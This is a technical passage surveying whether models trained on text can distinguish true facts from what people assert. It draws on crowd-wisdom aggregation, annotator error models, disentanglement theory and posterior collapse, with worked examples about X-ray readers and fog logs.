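Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, extend the idea to any finite number of possible answers. They ask people for their beliefs and ask a few of them to forecast the average belief. With two possible answers, two people's forecasts give two equations, which can be solved for the average belief expected if each answer were true. In both capital-city models the actual average confidence in yes is 0.5. For Columbia, the expected average is 0.5 if the answer is yes and 0.25 if it is no, so the answer is yes. For Philadelphia, it is 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.5 if it is no, so the answer is no.

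The additional information comes from the respondents, who know how opinion depends on the facts. Prelec and colleagues assume an unlimited number of respondents who reason perfectly, start from a common prior and receive evidence independently given the truth. If the three log-writers all predicted each other's entries, "fog" would be more common than they predicted whenever the bulletin had announced fog, so the rule would again recover what the bulletin said. Chen and colleagues relax independence but still need most people's evidence to be nearly independent, and they accept that this is poorly justified where everyone draws on the same few noisy news sources. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) notes that relaxing the common prior too far leaves almost no restrictions on what people may believe and predict.

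Web text rarely includes predictions of how other people will answer, although writers sometimes volunteer one. "Contrary to popular belief, Philadelphia is not the capital" contains both the writer's answer and a prediction that most people will disagree. A learner might be able to use such predictions, but conspiracy theorists also predict that most people will disagree with them, and nobody rewards any of these writers for predicting accurately.

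Researchers have tried to replace missing forecasts with statistics on how often sources' answers occur together. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) does this for language models. It proves that, under its assumptions, the rule of Prelec and colleagues does worse on average than a majority vote and an inverted version of the rule does better. Berti-Equille's implementation of the inverted rule made no significant difference on the exam questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers, it scored 53 per cent, while a majority vote scored 65 per cent.

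The impossibility theorem holds even for ideal respondents in unlimited numbers, but it assumes that the learner sees only their votes and confidences. Web text also contains reasons, descriptions of experiments and statements about related claims, and the theorem does not cover what a learner could infer from those.

### Goals and biases

Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about inferring what people want from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), they describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both parts. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always some planner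 that turns that reward function into that behaviour.

The simplest ways to explain a person's behaviour in terms of goals and a planner resemble the ways a truth variable can fail. One gives her no goals and a planner that produces her behaviour regardless, much as an unused truth variable leaves people's statements unconnected to the facts. Another assumes that she wants to do exactly what she does and plans perfectly, which resembles the copying solution, in which speakers are never wrong. A third assumes that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and that her planner gets everything backwards, which corresponds to swapping true and false.

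Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler theories, like that of the learner of Bengio and colleagues, does not rule out these pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. The reversed pair needs only the true pair and two minus signs, so it is almost as short. The pairs without real goals or real errors are among the shortest that fit the behaviour, because one can build them from it in a few steps. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is much longer than these. Their main reason is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a true account would have to specify how strongly, for which goods and for whom.

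Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour and environment completely, and that the programming language is a reasonable one in which operations such as a sign change are short. A learner with web text has far less information about the people who wrote it, so its position is worse. Their argument is weaker where it treats pairs as equally simple if their lengths differ by less than some constant. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a ten-bit difference gives the longer pair about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight. Simplicity may therefore disfavour the reversed pair, by an amount that depends on details of the language.

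A physicist who reversed the sign of a hidden quantity and every rule for measuring it would lose nothing, because the predictions would be the same. Someone who asks a model whether a dam has cracked needs the value of the hidden variable itself, with the right sign. Because of this difference, the argument isn't undermined by the objection that simplicity seems to serve physics well enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. For testimony, the shared assumption might be something like "people often see what is in front of them and usually report it." A learner could not get this from the statements alone, because people would write the same books in a world where the facts were reversed and they usually reported the opposite of what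 they saw.

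## Learning true labels from annotators who make mistakes

Since the 1970s, statisticians have handled conflicting reports by assuming that people are right more often than wrong, and using the reports themselves to estimate how often each person errs. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated individual error rates for people compiling patient records, even though no patient's true entry was known. Researchers now use methods based on theirs on labels from annotators, who sort photographs or mark up text to produce training data for neural networks.

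### Four X-rays and three readers

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora each look at the same four X-rays and say whether the bone is broken. For each X-ray, T is 1 if the bone is broken and 0 if not. The method's first guess at the probability that T is 1 is the share of readers who said yes.

| X-ray | Ann | Ben | Cora | Starting guess | After one round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
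| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.997 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 4 | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The method then treats these guesses as correct and estimates each reader's error table, which lists the probability of each answer given each true label. The guesses add up to 2, so the expected count is two breaks and two sound bones. Ann said yes to the first two X-rays, which account for 1.67 of the expected breaks and 0.33 of the expected sound bones. Dividing each by 2 gives an estimated probability of 0.83 that she says yes to a break and 0.17 that she says yes to a sound bone. Ben's estimates are the same, and Cora's are 0.67 and 0.33.

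Applying Bayes' rule to these tables gives new probabilities for the X-rays. On X-ray 2 the prior odds are even. Ann's yes multiplies them by five, Ben's yes multiplies them by five again, and Cora's no halves them, which gives odds of 12.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. The second round repeats both steps from the new probabilities. Ann's figures become 0.95 and 0.05, and Cora's become 0.53 and 0.47, so Cora's answers now barely change the probabilities. Further rounds approach a solution in which Ann and Ben never make mistakes and Cora guesses.

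Dawid and Skene call the procedure, the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, slow but sure. Its result depends on the starting guesses. The same steps would end in the swapped version, in which Ann and Ben are always wrong, if they started from the opposite guesses. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in related models and starts from the majority vote to avoid it.

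Twelve answers are too few to give much confidence in any of this. If Ben had copied Ann's answers, the table would look the same, but only two annotators would have answered independently, and they would disagree about X-rays 2 and 3.

### A classifier that sees the X-ray

The 1979 method uses only the annotators' answers. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (*Learning From Crowds*, 2010) added a classifier, a model that takes the item as input and outputs a probability for each label. Its output replaces the prior in Bayes' rule, so the estimate for an X-ray with one doubtful reading also uses evidence from similar X-rays. They estimated the classifier, the experts' error rates and the hidden labels together, and got better results than with a majority vote.

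Their classifier was a simple one. With a neural network the alternation becomes expensive, because, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, each round includes more training of the network. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, removed the alternation by placing a "crowd layer" on top of the network, with one small matrix per annotator. The matrices turn the network's output into a prediction of what each annotator will say, and ordinary training adjusts everything at once. In probabilities, for annotator r and item x, the idea is

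P(r says k | x) = Σ P(r says k | T=j) P(T=j | x), summed over the labels j

After training, one discards the crowd layer and keeps the classifier. Rodrigues and Pereira tested this on 1,000 photographs of eight kinds of scene. Each photograph had labels from about 2.5 online workers, who were right 69 per cent of the time on average. A network trained on majority votes classified 76.7 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 80.8 per cent for one trained on Dawid and Skene's estimates, 83.2 per cent for one trained with the crowd layer, and 90.0 per cent for one trained on the true labels.

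### How the classifier absorbs the errors

The formula does not force the classifier's output to be the probability of T. For example, in a large archive of clear X-rays, Ann might say yes to 90 per cent of breaks and 20 per cent of sound bones, while Ben says yes to 80 and 30 per cent respectively. In the correct solution, the classifier outputs 1 for breaks and 0 for sound bones, and the error tables hold those four percentages.

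Now suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 for breaks and 0.2 for sound bones. Ann's table becomes the identity, so the model treats her as always right. Under Ben's table, he says yes with probability 0.87 when T is 1 and 0.16 when it is 0. This predicts every answer exactly as well as the correct solution does. For a break, for example, Ben says yes with probability 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.16, which is 0.8. But the classifier now outputs the probability that Ann will say yes, so this is the copying solution, with Ann as the person copied. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) points out that infinitely many pairs of classifier and tables fit the answers equally well.

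If the second solution were right, Ben's mistakes would tend to fall on the same X-rays as Ann's, and if the first were right, their mistakes would be unrelated. The crowd layer cannot use this difference, because its training score takes each answer separately and ignores how often two readers agree on the same X-ray. That kind of agreement showed how reliable the three logbooks were.

An alternating method can use agreement between annotators only when items have several labels. Tanno and colleagues ran one on images of handwritten digits with a single label each. It returned error tables showing no mistakes for any of the five annotators, which made the classifier equivalent to one trained on the raw labels. This happens because the starting guess for each image is its only label, so the first error tables compare each annotator's labels with themselves. Bayes' rule then gives every other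 label probability zero, and the guess never changes.

### A penalty on accurate annotators

Tanno and colleagues add a penalty to the training score. For each annotator, they sum the probabilities of a correct answer over all the labels, and a higher total means a larger penalty. In the archive example, the correct solution has a combined total of 3.2 (1.7 for Ann and 1.5 for Ben), while the copying solution has 3.71 (2.0 and 1.71). The penalty therefore selects the correct solution. Training ends up attributing as much error to the annotators as their answers allow.

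For any classifier, an annotator's true rate of saying "broken" for broken bones must equal a weighted average of two entries in the estimated table: her rate of saying it when T is 1 and her rate when T is 0. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the estimated accuracy is never below the true accuracy. They are equal only when the classifier puts all its weight on the right label.

This argument requires the term for the correct label to be the largest. This means that, averaged over the annotators, people must use each label more often when it is right than when any other particular label is right. In the digit experiments, each of the five simulated annotators, when wrong, always confused a given digit with the same other digit. If two of them turn a 7 into a 1, then at 30 per cent accuracy the average annotator calls a 7 a 1 with probability 0.28, just under the 0.30 for calling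 a 1 a 1. At 25 per cent accuracy, these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, so the condition fails. In the experiments, the condition held at 30 per cent and failed at 25, and every method's accuracy fell steeply once it failed.

The penalty can also mislead when the items are unclear. Suppose Ann makes no mistakes because she has examined the patients, but the X-rays are so blurred that only nine in ten bones that look broken are broken. The solution with the identity table is then correct, but the penalty rules it out. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a single true label for each image, which fails for ambiguous ones. Many claims in text would pose the same problem, because the available evidence leaves them in doubt.

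The measured gain was small. Tanno and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with four simulated annotators who were right 45 per cent of the time on average. One of them consistently attached the wrong names to categories. The results, averaged over three runs, were these:

| Training method | Accuracy, all four label each image | Accuracy, one label per image |
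|---|---|---|
| Tables for each annotator, with penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| Tables for each annotator, no penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| Alternating method | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| Plain network, no tables | 52.3% | 36.0% |

The penalty added about one percentage point, far less than using separate tables and training them jointly with the network. But it cut the tables' average error by nearly half when every annotator labelled every image. It is unclear why the version without a penalty avoids the copying solution so well. Tanno and colleagues attribute this to an unexplained robustness of deep networks to wrong labels. It may also help that the tables start near the identity, and that the same network learns from all four annotators, who err in different ways, so no single one is an easy substitute for the truth.

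Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, object that the theorem behind the penalty assumes unlimited data. They prove that joint training approximately recovers both parts from a finite sample, without the penalty or independent annotators. Their proof requires some items whose features make the label almost certain and, for each label, a specialist who uses it almost exactly when it applies. This is a mild requirement with ten categories, because a specialist in cats can still confuse dogs with birds. It is severe for a yes/no truth variable, because someone who says "true" almost exactly when a claim is true is right about almost every claim.

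Even where these methods pick the right label, they often give poor probabilities. Wullschleger and colleagues compared them on six data sets that had both crowd labels and expert answers. Some methods beat majority voting on F1, which balances false alarms against misses, but none significantly improved both F1 and calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and how often the answers are right. The methods with the best F1 seemed to be badly calibrated, which is a serious fault if the aim is a posterior.

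### Sources that copy one another

Research on truth discovery, or finding what is true when websites conflict, dealt with copying early. Two sources that share a rare mistake have probably copied it, while two that agree on a true fact may both have looked it up. In 2009 Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used shared false values to detect copying and gave copied statements less weight.

In Berti-Equille's test of 13 AI agents, the alternating method had no such correction, and its accuracy had fallen by 11 percentage points after 18 rounds. The first round was a plain majority vote. Each later round raised the estimated reliability of the large, weak family because its members agreed with each other, which is also how Ann and Ben gained their perfect records.

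Her correction counts a family as about one vote. It weights the logarithm of each agent's contribution to Bayes' rule by one divided by the size of the agent's group. If Ann and Ben form a group, each gets a weight of a half and Cora keeps a weight of one. X-rays 2 and 3 are then tied, as they should be when two witnesses disagree.

Berti-Equille tried finding the groups by the agents' known base models, by how often agents give the same answer, and by shared mistakes, as in the older work on websites. To compare these methods, she added fake agents that all gave the same wrong answers to a set of school science questions. Grouping by base model kept accuracy near 86 per cent however many fakes she added. When the fakes appeared to come from different models, grouping by agreement still reached about 72 per cent. Grouping by shared mistakes fell to about 46 per cent. This method counts an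 answer as a mistake if it differs from the current estimate of the truth. Once the fakes were the majority, they determined that estimate, so they seemed to make no mistakes.

Grouping agents by base model can lose a lot of accuracy when a group is right. Adding ten noisy copies of the best agent raised the majority vote's accuracy on the exam questions from 61 to 81 per cent, while the grouped vote stayed at about 71. Among randomly chosen smaller pools, the grouped vote beat the majority vote in 98 per cent of pools where the largest family was weaker than the rest, and lost in 84 per cent of pools where the largest family was the strongest. On 10,000 questions, grouping raised the full pool's accuracy from 67.4 to 70.7 per cent.

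Choosing the single agent with the best record on 20 labelled exam questions gave about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for the method without labels. But when Berti-Equille fixed up to a fifth of the exam answers to their true values inside the method and let the estimates adjust, accuracy on the remaining questions changed by at most a tenth of a percentage point. With 13 agents, each known answer adds only one observation to an agent's record.

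### From answer sheets to web text

All these methods need a long record for each source. Tanno and colleagues also used 240,000 heart scans labelled by eight people, an average of at least 30,000 labels per person, and the estimated tables separated the six sonographers from the two untrained users. Few web authors leave such a record, and many claims appear only once. A learner could give one error table to a whole type of source, such as local newspapers, but it would treat careful and careless newspapers alike.

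An error table also assumes that a person's chance of error depends only on the true label. The table can reverse the answers of Tanno's annotator with the wrong names because he errs consistently, but liars choose which statements to falsify. Suppose a company makes a hundred statements about its products and the only false one hides a costly defect. A table built from all hundred gives the company an error rate of 1 per cent, so the false statement is trusted as much as the rest. Honest sources can err selectively too, since a popular misconception misleads people who are otherwise reliable. Wullschleger and colleagues allow for hard items by letting the chance of a correct answer fall as an item gets harder, but they have to estimate the difficulty from the same answers.

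Annotators work through a set list of questions, and Berti-Equille's method requires a known, finite set of answers to each. Web text has no such list, so a learner has to decide whether "the Sunday ferry has stopped" and "no boats at weekends this winter" make the same claim, and whether a third sentence contradicts them. Copying is also harder to spot. On a question with four options, two independent agents that both err will choose the same wrong option about a third of the time, so repeated matches suggest copying, whereas two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match.

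People also choose what to write about. Ibrahim and colleagues assume that chance decides which annotator labels which item, and the crowd layer leaves out missing labels. In the earlier example of the town, 30 per cent of people would say that a sound dam had cracked, and 90 per cent would say so of a cracked one. If the dam is sound, 300 people in a thousand spread the rumour and 700 say nothing. A method that treats silence as a missing label receives 300 yeses and no negative labels. Counting the silent people would make it almost certain that the dam was sound. That requires knowing how many people were in a position to comment, but an archive of text records only those who did.

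## What the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement does and does not show

Dawid and Skene and their successors assign the hidden variable a role in advance. It has one possible value for each label, and every annotator's error table depends on it. Many neural networks learn hidden variables that have no assigned role, and researchers have asked whether each variable will still come to represent one real feature of the world. The best-known theorem gives a negative answer. It covers hidden factors in general, but it does not prove that a network trained on text must confuse what is true with what people say.

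### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

Suppose some pictures show discs that vary only in size and brightness. A disentangled representation has one coordinate that changes only with size and another that changes only with brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled pictures alone cannot guarantee such a representation.

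Their theorem takes two or more latent factors z₁, …, z_d that are independent of each other and have a probability density, which means that they vary continuously. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the range of z onto itself, for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z and yet

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j

A change in any one factor therefore changes every component of f(z). A second model can use ẑ = f(z) as its latent variables and undo f before it produces a picture. This model gives every picture the same probability as the original model, although each of its variables mixes all the factors. A method trained only on pictures cannot distinguish the two models, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

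The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two factors. Let z₁ (size) and z₂ (brightness) be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density at a point depends only on the distance from the centre, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Both new variables have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are again independent normal variables. But changing ẑ₁ alone changes both the size and the brightness of the disc. Any other angle works too, except multiples of 90 degrees. If the factors are not normal, one can stretch each separately until it is normal, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

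Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six existing methods for encouraging disentanglement, with six settings of each method and 50 random starting points per setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59 per cent. The rest came from the random starting point. The researchers then picked the setting that scored best on one run and compared it with a randomly chosen model on another. When the images and the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent when only the images were chosen at random, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure was too. Measures that needed no labels, such as how well a model reconstructed its images, did not reliably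 identify the good models either.

The impossibility result does not rule out disentanglement in practice. Real data may have structure that a learner can exploit, but only if the learner's assumptions match that structure.

### Truth and assertion are not size and brightness

The theorem is about mixing hidden factors with each other, but what the text asserts (A) is in the data. A model that replaced A with a mixture of A and what is true (T) would no longer predict the text. The theorem could apply at most to T and other hidden variables, such as the diarist's belief about the lake or the radio bulletin that three log-writers copied.

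These variables are not independent of T, since the diarist usually believes in a freeze because there was one, but this dependence gives little protection against the impossibility result. Locatello and colleagues proved the result only for independent factors but expect a similar one to hold for dependent factors. Dependent variables can also be redescribed in terms of independent ones. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of T, and suppose the diarist believes in a freeze if U is below 0.8 when the lake is frozen or below 0.04 when it is open. Her belief is then determined by T and U, and her error rates are exactly the same as before.

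The fact that T is a yes/no variable matters more. Two yes/no variables have four combinations of values, and there are only 24 ways to relabel them, so the theorem's infinite family doesn't exist here. If the variables are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the four combinations have probabilities 0.06, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.56. These are all different, so a one-to-one relabelling that preserves the distribution has to leave every combination where it is. Two fair coins are an exception, because replacing the second coin with a variable that records whether the coins match still gives a pair of independent fair coins.

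The bulletin example still had infinitely many solutions, but because the probabilities connecting the fog to the bulletin were free to vary, not because of relabelling. That failure is also worse than a rotation, which loses no information because it is one-to-one. Someone who learns the angle can rotate ẑ back and recover the size and brightness of every disc. If T merely repeats the bulletin, the model has no record of whether there was fog on the days when the bulletin was wrong.

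So the theorem's general lesson carries over, which is that a good fit to the data does not determine what a latent variable means. The complete mixing and the impossibility do not carry over. For example, *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) gives conditions under which the data identify several layers of yes/no latent variables, much as three independent logbooks identified the fog. The theorem also does not estimate how often training would reach a mixed model when an unmixed one fits equally well.

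### Side information that varies with the data

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, rule out the rotation by adding an observed variable u to each data point, such as a date or a class label. The latent factors must be independent given u, and their distributions must change with u, while the process that generates data from them stays the same. Suppose disc size has variance 1 on weekdays and 4 at weekends, and brightness always has variance 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the two rotated factors have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 at weekends, which violates the assumption that they are independent given u.

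Their theorem covers n factors, each with k statistics that depend on u, and requires nk + 1 sufficiently different values of u. Those statistics can then be recovered up to a linear transformation, which further conditions usually reduce to a reordering. Recovery fails if the factors are normal and only their averages change with u, because the rotated factors still fit the data equally well. In a simulation with five factors and 40 values of u, the recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that did not use u failed to recover them.

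Text consists of discrete symbols, and the result has not been proved for discrete data. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their proof for that case after finding an error, though their simulations suggest the result may hold there too. In *Binary Independent Component Analysis*, Hyttinen, Barin-Pacela and Hyvärinen (2021) studied yes/no observations that depend on continuous hidden sources. They proved that two observed variables are too few to make the model identifiable, even with side information, but their experiments suggest that more variables are enough.

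For a yes/no truth variable, we can check directly whether a date helps. Suppose there is fog on 60 per cent of winter days and 20 per cent of summer days. The lighthouse keeper and the ferry captain err independently, and in both seasons each records fog with probability 0.9 when there is fog and 0.4 when there isn't.

| Season | A given log records fog | Both logs do |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.70 | 0.55 |
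| Summer | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Two logs without dates were not enough to determine how often there was fog. With dates, they give six numbers for six unknowns, and the only solutions are the true one and the one that swaps fog with clear weather. Dates help because the frequency of fog changes with the season while the writers' habits stay the same. If both writers copied the bulletin, the dates would show only how often it announced fog in each season. Each new season would add one equation and one unknown, the frequency of fog in that season.

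The venue of a statement is less useful because it tends to change both the facts under discussion and how people report them. Suppose one newspaper makes a certain kind of claim in 50 per cent of cases and another in 70 per cent. With the writers' error rates above, such claims might be true in 20 per cent of the first paper's cases and 60 per cent of the second's. The second paper would also reach 70 per cent if such claims were true in 20 per cent of cases at both papers and its writers made the claim in 65 per cent of the cases where it was false.

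The source's name has a similar role, since it mainly affects how facts turn into statements, and that process has to stay fixed. A learner needs source names to track each source's error rate, but a claim doesn't become more or less true when someone else repeats it. A "someone said" tag attached to every sentence can't serve as u, because u must take at least two values. The tag would vary if developers left it off claims they had verified, but its usefulness would then come from showing the learner which claims have known truth values.

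### Pairs that differ in few respects

Two frames taken a moment apart in a video of a robot arm usually differ in only a few factors. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that such pairs can identify the factors even if the learner knows only how many changed and not which. If two discs differ in size but not brightness, both rotated coordinates differ, so the rotated model gets the number of changes wrong. The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous, that a smooth, reversible function turns them into pictures, and that the sets of shared factors vary enough from pair to pair to single out each factor. Across more than 15,000 trained models, the method reliably learned disentangled representations, even though it had to estimate the number of changes. The earlier *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*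 (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) covers cases where the learner knows how the two items in a pair are related.

Source names and dates would let a learner form similar pairs from text. The keeper's entries on consecutive days share a writer but perhaps not the weather, while entries by the keeper and the captain on the same day share the weather but not the writer. Comparing many such pairs can separate the weather from the writers' habits. But if every writer copies the same bulletin, these comparisons can't separate the fog from the bulletin, because the theorem requires a reversible function from hidden factors to text, and the copying makes it irreversible.

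A newspaper story and its later correction make a more informative pair. The event is the same in both, but the newspaper's belief about it has changed. A learner that assumes this can represent belief and truth as different variables. But it still needs a way to determine which statement is true, because newspapers sometimes replace a correct statement with a wrong one.

### A few true labels

The impossibility theorem assumes that the learner never observes the factors, so it doesn't apply once some examples have labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four sets of images to find out how many labels are needed. With 100 labelled images, between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of each set, they could pick out the well-disentangled models from a batch trained without labels. Using the same few labels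 during training worked better still. The results held when each label had a 10 per cent chance of being random, and when the labels were coarse or covered only two of the factors.

Labels for T would have to come from something other than testimony, because a network would also learn any misconception that labellers share. The choice of claims matters too. If majority opinion is wrong about one claim in a hundred, a random sample of 100 correctly labelled claims has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of the errors, and the consensus solution would then fit every label. Developers would learn much more from 100 claims on which the evidence and popular opinion disagree.

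### Concepts recovered from language models

Recent work applies the same kind of theory to language models, and asks whether next-word training alone recovers the concepts behind a text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete hidden concepts generate both the text so far and the next word. Under their conditions, the model's internal representation of a text x is approximately

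f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c | x)] + b

where c runs over the possible combinations of concepts, b is a constant and A is here a matrix that mixes their log-probabilities, not the assertion variable. Next-word training thus recovers the posterior over concepts, up to a linear mixture. They tested a consequence of this on 27 concepts, using pairs of texts that differ in only one. In models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families, a classifier trained to detect one concept lined up with the change in the representation that the concept produced, and much less with the changes that other concepts produced.

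If T were one of those concepts, the model would represent its posterior probability internally. But the approximation requires the text to determine the concepts almost completely. This is plausible for whether a sentence is in English or French, and for whether it asserts that a lake froze (A). It is not plausible for whether the lake did freeze (T), because even the honest diary left the probability of that at 0.83. The result therefore applies much better to a variable like A than to T.

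Finding one concept inside the mixture is a further problem. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to undo the mixing without labels. They point out that many different sets of concepts produce the same representations, which is the same difficulty as with the rotated discs. They assume that only a few concepts are active in any one text, but acknowledge that several solutions may still fit equally well and that some may capture only noise. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) notes that earlier work on language models identified only groups of mixed concepts, and gives conditions for matching each learned concept to a single true one.

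*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) recovers discrete hidden states behind a model's reasoning by grouping observed situations that have the same consequences for the other observed variables. Each group becomes one hidden state. Two winters could leave identical diaries, ferry logs and letters even though the lake froze in only one of them. Both winters would have the same consequences for every text, so the method would assign them to the same state.

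## How this differs from posterior collapse

When several hidden variables fit the same text equally well, the training method determines which one a model learns. Researchers who train a world model and an inference network together have known since at least 2015 that the latent variable often stays at its prior whatever the data, a failure they call posterior collapse. When this happens to a truth variable T, T is unused and holds no information about the text. In the copying solution, T also fails to represent the world, but it holds as much information about the text as it can. Methods that fix posterior collapse can therefore push T towards copying.

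### The training objective

A variational autoencoder consists of an inference network and a decoder, the part of the world model that turns latent variables into data. For a single log entry A, training maximises

ELBO = E_q[ln P(A | T)] − KL(q(T | A) ‖ P(T))

Here q(T | A) is the inference network's output. The first term, the reconstruction, draws T from q and takes the logarithm of the probability that the decoder then gives to the actual entry, averaged over draws. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior. If q is the probability the network gives to T = 1 and π is the prior, the divergence is

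q ln(q/π) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − π))

It is zero when q equals π and positive otherwise.

The ELBO is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds ln P(A), the log-probability of the entry under the world model. It falls short by the divergence between q and the world model's posterior. With a perfect inference network this gap is zero, and the score depends only on how well the model predicts the entry.

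One can also read the objective as the length of a message. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) describes a sender who first transmits the latent variable and then the data, given the latent. The divergence is the length of the first part, and the reconstruction term is the length of the second. The model uses the latent only when this two-part message is an efficient way to send the data.

### Why latents go unused

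In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) wanted a latent variable to capture a sentence's topic and style. Their decoder predicted each word from the latent and the preceding words. In nearly every training run, the KL divergence between the latent's posterior and its prior fell to zero, because the decoder could ignore the latent and still predict text about as well as an ordinary language model. Early in training, improving those predictions was easier than using a noisy latent, and once the decoder stopped using the latent, almost no training signal reached the inference network.

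They tried two remedies together. Annealing multiplies the divergence by a weight that rises from zero to one during training. Word dropout hides some of the earlier words from the decoder. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the resulting model had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 101, including a divergence of 2, while a plain language model scored 100. When the decoder received no earlier words, the divergence rose to 15. The negative log-likelihood was then 125, compared with 135 for a plain language model with the same restriction.

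He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) later attributed posterior collapse to the order in which the two networks learn, in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*. They tracked 500 data points during training and found that the world model's posteriors began to move away from the prior while the inference network's outputs stayed where they were. The objective penalises any gap between the two, so training pulled the posteriors back. He and colleagues then trained the inference network until it stopped improving before each update of the decoder. On a collection of Yahoo text, this raised the divergence from 0.0 to 5.6. The loss fell only from 329.0 to 328.2, so it was almost the same whether or not the model used its latent.

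Many researchers had blamed the divergence term for collapse, since it rewards staying at the prior. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, tested this in linear VAEs, which they could analyze exactly. They proved that the ELBO in these models has no local maxima that the likelihood lacks. Collapse can still happen when the decoder assumes too much random noise in the data, because the model then attributes real variation to noise. Collapse therefore doesn't require a powerful decoder.

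In those linear models, the collapsed solution is worse than the best one, and training may get stuck there. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, describe cases in which a collapsed solution is just as good. In one example, 5,000 data points come from two well-separated clusters, and a latent variable represents cluster membership. One solution gives each cluster its own distribution. Another uses a flexible decoder to fit the same distribution, covering both clusters, for both values of the latent. The two solutions have the same likelihood, but in the second the latent carries no information about the data. Wang and colleagues prove that the posterior equals the prior exactly when the likelihood of the data doesn't depend on the latent. This holds even with exact inference.

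*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) had already shown how widespread such ties are. It splits the negative ELBO into a rate, which is the average divergence, and a distortion, which is the average reconstruction cost. Given unlimited flexibility, models can trade one for the other without changing the total. The extremes are a rate of zero, where the decoder models the data without using the latent, and a distortion of zero, where the latent is a complete copy of the data. In a simulation with a true yes/no latent that shared 0.5 nats of information with the data (a nat is about 1.44 bits), ordinary training matched the data perfectly but gave a rate of 0.0002 nats. When trained towards a rate of 0.5, the same model reached 0.4999 and recovered the two true clusters.

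Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended these results in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, deriving a threshold for nonlinear models with normally distributed noise. The latent becomes useless once the decoder's noise variance exceeds the data's variance in its most variable direction. On simulated data where that variance was 1, the divergence reached zero at a noise variance of 1. *λ-VAE* (2026) still describes variational autoencoders as prone to partial or complete collapse.

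In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) considers posterior collapse a modern case of an old problem in psychology. Charles Spearman explained people's scores on different tests by a single hidden factor, general intelligence. Edwin Wilson, reviewing Spearman's 1927 book, pointed out that more than one constructed variable could serve as that factor. Peeters shows that this uncertainty vanishes as the number of measurements that fit the model grows without limit. Logs copied from one radio bulletin do not meet that condition, since they are measurements of the bulletin rather than of the fog.

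### One log entry and three equal scores

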